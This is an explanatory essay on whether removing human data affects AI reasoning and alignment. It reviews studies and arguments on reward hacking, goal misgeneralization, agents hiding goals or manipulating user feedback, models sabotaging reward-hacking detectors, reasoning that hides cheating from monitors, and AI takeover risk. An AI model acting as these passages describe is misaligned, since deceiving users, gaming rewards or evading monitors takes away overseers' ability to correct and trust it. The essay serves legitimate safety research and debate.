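People choose the tests of reasoning, and they tend to test abilities they value in themselves. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests designed for people may reveal only what language models have in common with people. Nobody would test whether a person can decode ciphers with improbable answers unless they already suspected that probability mattered. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that people had already defined.

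A good score also doesn't show how a system reached its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any conversational test of that length by looking up the answers, without reasoning.

The simplest version of this explanation, a stored table of answers, fails when the table would be too large to store. A table of all sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, which a large model could store. For two 20-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10^39 entries, far more than any computer could hold. A model that reliably adds randomly chosen 20-digit numbers therefore can't be relying on such a table, but it might still combine many narrow rules that each cover some cases. Merullo and colleagues cite one study that found a "bag of heuristics" behind language models'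 arithmetic and another that found they add numbers using trigonometry. Both groups had to look inside the models to find this out.

Controlled training could provide better evidence. In experiments with artificial problems, researchers can already decide exactly which examples a model sees at each stage. They could use the same approach to test each claim that reasoning can be separated from the data and goals that shaped it.

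| Claim | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is separate from knowledge | The facts in the training text, or whether it includes them | Worked problems, model size and computation | Equal success on new problems that supply the necessary facts |
| Reasoning is separate from the training distribution | How common each kind of problem and answer is in training | The steps each problem needs | Equal accuracy and equally long working on common and rare cases |
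| Reasoning is separate from goals | The reward | Starting model, problems and computation | After switching to the other reward, a model catches up much faster than a fresh copy of the starting model |

The last comparison needs a fresh copy because both systems may have learned most of their mathematics before their rewards differed. It would also be worth repeating the comparison with randomly initialized networks, to see how much of the shared ability came from pretraining.

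Researchers could also train one model on natural data and another only on generated programs, as Cowsik and colleagues did, until both do equally well on the same reasoning task. They could then test both models on longer problems than either had seen, and remove matching internal components from each. If the two models succeeded and failed in the same ways, they would probably have learned a similar procedure from different data. Current program-trained models are good enough for this test only on simple tasks. The strongest language models are also unsuitable, because outside researchers usually cannot inspect their training data or change their parameters.

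## What removing human data does to alignment with human values

A computer can check a proof without human input, but it cannot work out what people want without information from them. Suppose a person has 20 independent yes-or-no preferences about how an assistant should behave. About a million combinations are possible, and the assistant cannot find the right one by computation alone. It needs 20 bits of information, which it could get from the person's writing, answers to questions, or reactions. A system can therefore learn what people want without human text, as long as it gets the information from people in some other way.

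Alignment means that a system tries to do what people want of it, which takes more than knowing what they want. A con artist also knows a great deal about what people want, but uses that knowledge to exploit them. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very capable planner could have the same knowledge and almost any goal. The dispute about human data is therefore partly about where a system's motives would come from if it never learned to imitate people.

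### A reward function that users can correct

Silver and Sutton want machines to learn from measurements such as heart rate or exam results. They accept that a machine built to maximise one such measurement would not do whatever its user asked. They propose using a second neural network to compute the reward. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the rest of the world, and outputs a single number.

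Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent uses large amounts of its own experience to try to maximise the current reward. At the upper level, the user's feedback changes the reward function so that maximising it satisfies the user better. The upper level needs much less data, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning.

Silver and Sutton think this arrangement could make systems safer. An agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change course. People could also correct a bad reward function by trial and error. If a system's goal were to make paperclips, for example, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone starts to game them. They admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment, that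 agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

### Why a learner might be indifferent to people

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that systems built under this plan would not care whether people lived or died, and would cooperate with people or deceive them depending on which better served their goals.

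The argument starts with the difference between learning a fact and acquiring a motive. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do, especially people they admire, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward system. An artificial learner would lack such drives unless its designers supplied them. Without them, it could become expert at predicting people's feelings and still treat those feelings only as facts to plan around.

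Byrnes thinks language models differ from agents that learn from experience because of how pretraining works. When the next letter in the training text is "a", training directly makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context. A model trained on many kind replies therefore tends to write kind replies, even if it is never rewarded for kindness. This doesn't happen automatically in a robot that learns from experience, because the sights and sounds it observes are not the motor commands it sends. So Byrnes takes a chatbot's friendliness as some evidence that it is not secretly hostile, but would not be reassured by friendliness in the kind of agent Silver and Sutton describe.

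Reward functions can also go wrong in two ways. The first is reward hacking, as when a program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by driving in circles with its boat on fire instead of finishing the race. The second is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent chooses between plans using a learned estimate of their value that may differ from the true reward in new situations. For example, people who avoid an addictive drug judge that taking it would be bad before they try it, even though their brains would reward them for it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the reward. A machine that edited its own reward function in this way would be hard for its programmers to predict or control.

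Developers usually deal with both problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off, and changing its reward or environment. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing profitable systems, until an agent is good enough at planning to anticipate it. Such an agent has a reason to hide any goal that developers would change if they discovered it. Years of successful fixes would therefore be poor evidence that the next one will work.

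### Whether feedback can find a safe reward

Byrnes tests the plan by looking for ways an agent could earn the rewards without helping the user. An agent rewarded for steps counted by a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for the user's result on a Spanish exam could bribe the examiner.

An invented example shows why adjusting the reward may not be enough. Suppose the reward for a fitness assistant is

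reward = w · (steps / 1,000) + (1 − w) · (hours of sleep)

where the user's feedback sets w anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Plan | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep recorded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach the user | 8,000 | 7 | 7 + w |
| Put the tracker in a paint shaker | 60,000 | 7 | 7 + 53w |
| Sedate the user | 2,000 | 12 | 12 − 10w |

Sedation gets the highest reward when w is below about 0.08, and the paint shaker does when w is higher. Coaching is never the best plan, so no amount of adjusting w through feedback would produce a good value. Byrnes makes the same objection to a reward built from 100 signals. Even a clever method for choosing between reward functions doesn't help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour.

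Silver and Sutton could answer that their reward network is more flexible than this formula. It could respond directly to complaints, and a user who found the tracker in a paint shaker would surely complain. Byrnes replies that the agent could then manipulate this feedback too, by deceiving users or forcing them to give good feedback.

The plan therefore depends on users noticing a problem while they can still correct it. That is reasonable for a weak agent, and Byrnes agrees that ordinary corrections work for now. The disagreement is about agents that can outwit their users. Silver and Sutton have only sketched their plan, and Byrnes's near certainty that it would fail rests on reasoning about algorithms and comparisons with people, not on experiments. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he did not "want to claim that we have the answers".

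Rewarding an agent only for short-term results might reduce the danger, since an agent with an hour to improve someone's fitness has little to gain from seizing power. But it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a better reward function probably exists, because the brain's reward system produces at least some people who are both capable and kind. Nobody knows how that part of the brain works. If Byrnes is right, a machine could in principle get its concern for people from a well-designed reward, without learning to imitate human text.

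### Would cheating hold a system back?

One commenter on Byrnes's post was more hopeful, arguing that reward hacking also limits what a system can do. AlphaZero could keep improving partly because it couldn't cheat at a simulated game of Go. A research agent rewarded for impressive papers might learn to write papers that look good but are wrong. If so, companies would have to learn to design rewards that are hard to game before they could build very capable agents, and the same methods would help with alignment.

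Byrnes replied that companies could get useful work from an agent without solving the general problem. A person could hold a button that delivers the reward and press it only once the results are clear, for instance when the agent has earned a billion dollars and the money has been in the bank for a while. Byrnes expects any truly general system to be able to learn from such rare rewards. The agent would work well until it became able to seize the button.

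The commenter objected that having people check the work would be slow and remove most of the benefit of automation. Byrnes answered that a person can judge a result without understanding how the agent achieved it, just as anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps off the rain. But he accepted that the button would not work for alignment research itself, because the agent would learn to produce arguments that convince people, whether or not they are correct. Another commenter expected developers to fix reward hacking in every case they test, and thought the important question was how capable systems would be when the fixes stopped working.

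Progress since that exchange in 2025 gives the hopeful argument only limited support. Models can now prove major theorems, even though no one has found a general solution to reward hacking. However, mathematics is a poor test of whether cheating holds systems back elsewhere, because proof checkers make cheating unusually difficult.

A reader suggested that reinforcement learning can only teach an agent to care about its reward, so any concern for the outside world has to come from its design or from imitation. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that agents come to want whatever has usually come just before a reward, as people want particular foods and friendships more than a drug that would produce the same feeling. This makes it possible for an agent to value something in the world, but does not ensure that it will value people's welfare.

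### Testing agents in a simulated world

In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver has since proposed training agents in simulations as another safeguard, so that developers can see how the agents behave towards others. He has said little about what these simulations would contain.

In simulation, developers could give an agent thousands of chances to cheat or harm another agent without hurting anyone. They could also change one feature of its training at a time and repeat the test. But if they kept changing the agent until it behaved well, they would be using the procedure Byrnes expects to fail, because an agent that hid its aims would pass as easily as one with good aims.

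This worry has some basis in the behaviour of existing models. In a November 2026 lecture, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). An agent that had spent its whole existence in a simulation and had never read about AI testing might be less suspicious, and could then behave more honestly. But its behaviour towards simulated characters may not show how it would treat people. In Diplomacy, for example, the self-play program DORA cooperated well with copies of itself but badly with people.

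### What models learn from text about AI

Human text can also make alignment worse. It includes instructions for fraud, examples of manipulation and many stories in which machines turn against their makers. When a prompt describes a language model as an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AI systems in its training text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. All four learned from about 550 billion tokens of text, but the researchers varied what the text contained about AI. For one version, they used a word filter to remove documents that discussed AI or showed intelligent machines in a bad light, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added documents written by language models, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes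 situations. The systems made the choice people would want in one set of documents but not in the other.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second group.

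| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with related documents | Questions without related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI made the model choose worse actions, but adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful action and rejects it. A model that has never read about such choices may not know why the harmful action is wrong.

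The harm from bad examples is less clear than the benefit from good ones. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the 51% in the table could partly reflect confusion. The extra bad examples also made no difference on the second group of questions.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of a kind of bad behaviour it has already learned about.

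Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 35% to 30% when the researchers added the documents throughout pretraining. It did not fall when they added the documents only near the end, and most of the benefit for alignment remained.

These results show that pretraining text can influence a model's choices even after later training. But the test had models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers also trained each version only once and did not use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the training stage that has most changed recent reasoning models. Language models wrote both the added documents and the test questions, so the good examples did not have to come directly from people. But those language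 models had learned from human text, as had all four models tested.

### Systems that know little about people

Some researchers have suggested going much further than a filter by building systems that know almost nothing about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the general case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), arguing that a system without a detailed model of human minds would have difficulty manipulating them. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version called STEM AI, which would learn only from mathematics, science and engineering. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed raising agents in simulated worlds that contain no information about the real one, so that developers could test whether the agents care about each other before releasing them.

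The idea makes most sense for theorem proving. If a system can output only proofs, and Lean checks every one, its users do not need it to share their values. They still have to make sure that it can't output anything else.

A system that knows nothing about people is limited outside mathematics. It cannot give medical advice or tell whether a plan would upset someone. It also could not use the safeguard that Silver and Sutton rely on, because an agent has to understand human distress before it can respond to it.

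It may also be hard to keep a system ignorant of people. Human mathematics carries information about them in its names, notation and choice of problems, and every correction from a developer adds more. If Byrnes is right, a capable system that discovered people late would learn about them as it learns about anything else, without coming to want to protect them. Tice and colleagues' experiment offers a little evidence against relying on ignorance, since knowing less about AI helped the filtered model less than good examples helped another model. But the filtered model had still read a great deal about people, so it is far from the system these proposals describe.

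### Whether reasoning stays readable

When a model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, people can look for signs that it is planning to cheat. The model learns that language from human text, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives it no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.

DeepSeek saw an early sign of this in R1-Zero, which often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, probably because its pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. When Guo and colleagues trained the later model R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They report that the reward slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell a little.

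Readable reasoning is worth a small loss of accuracy, and someone who knows both languages could read R1-Zero's reasoning anyway. But companies that compete on test scores have some incentive to avoid even a small loss. Silver and Sutton expect a much larger change. They think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought. A system learning from experience could, in their view, find a better one, perhaps using lists of numbers instead of words. They give no experimental evidence of this for language models. If it happened, developers would lose a way of monitoring their systems that now takes almost no extra effort.

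Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and selected cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Starting from human text gives developers reasoning they can read, but the rewards used in later training affect how much that reasoning reveals.

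### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

The Absolute Zero Reasoner sets its own programming problems. While creating one, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need oversight.

One sentence is weak evidence of a dangerous goal. The model was told to write difficult problems, and it had been trained on plenty of human text in which machines talk this way. It only wrote a confusing program. A system trained without human text could not have written the sentence, but it might have developed a similar aim without producing anything that would alarm researchers.

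A controlled study by Anthropic provided better evidence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues further trained a pretrained language model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. One method was to end a program early with a signal that made it look as though every test had passed.

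At the same point in training that the model learned to cheat at programming, it began to misbehave on unrelated tests. It pretended to share its developers' goals and cooperated with people who had harmful goals. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

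One of the most effective remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depended on what the model took cheating to mean. In human text, people who cheat in one way often behave badly in others, and the model seems to have learned this association in pretraining. If so, human data helped to turn a narrow fault into a general one. A learner without human text would not have the association, so it might cheat at programming without becoming hostile in other ways. It would also have no concept of a trustworthy assistant for developers to reinforce.

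Tice and colleagues tried to use pretraining documents about well-behaved AI to prevent a related problem, in which training on one narrow kind of unsafe data makes a model misbehave broadly. The documents did not prevent it, so good examples in pretraining are not a dependable defence against what a model learns later.

Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that companies train models to get high scores rather than to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people would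 be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

These figures are one expert's judgement, and the experiments on reward hacking cannot confirm them. Christiano's explanation still matters to the debate over human data because it concerns systems that learned from vast amounts of human text. He evidently does not think this start makes them safe once developers reward them for scores. Byrnes, writing in 2025, was less worried about language models because most of their behaviour then came from pretraining. The more of it that comes from reinforcement learning, the more his argument about Silver and Sutton's agents also applies to language models.

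### A test for learners without human data

All of these measurements come from language models. Nobody has built a system trained without human data that is capable enough to deceive people in the real world, so the claim that such a system would do so by default is still a prediction. AlphaZero provides no evidence either way, because it can only make moves in a game and its goal is to win, which is exactly what its designers wanted.

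Researchers could start with a smaller experiment, training two agents to the same level of ability in a simulated world, one starting from a language model and the other from random parameters. Both would earn the same reward, which would have a loophole that agents could exploit by harming a third party. The researchers could then compare how often each agent used the loophole, whether it did so more when it appeared to be unobserved, and how much feedback was needed to stop this behavior. If the agent that started from human text used the loophole less, that would support Byrnes's view that imitation gives models something like human scruples.

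A fair comparison would be difficult. The agent with a language model might recognise the situation from stories about AI tests and behave well for that reason. The agent without one would need far more training to reach the same level, which would give it many more chances to discover that exploiting the loophole increases its reward.
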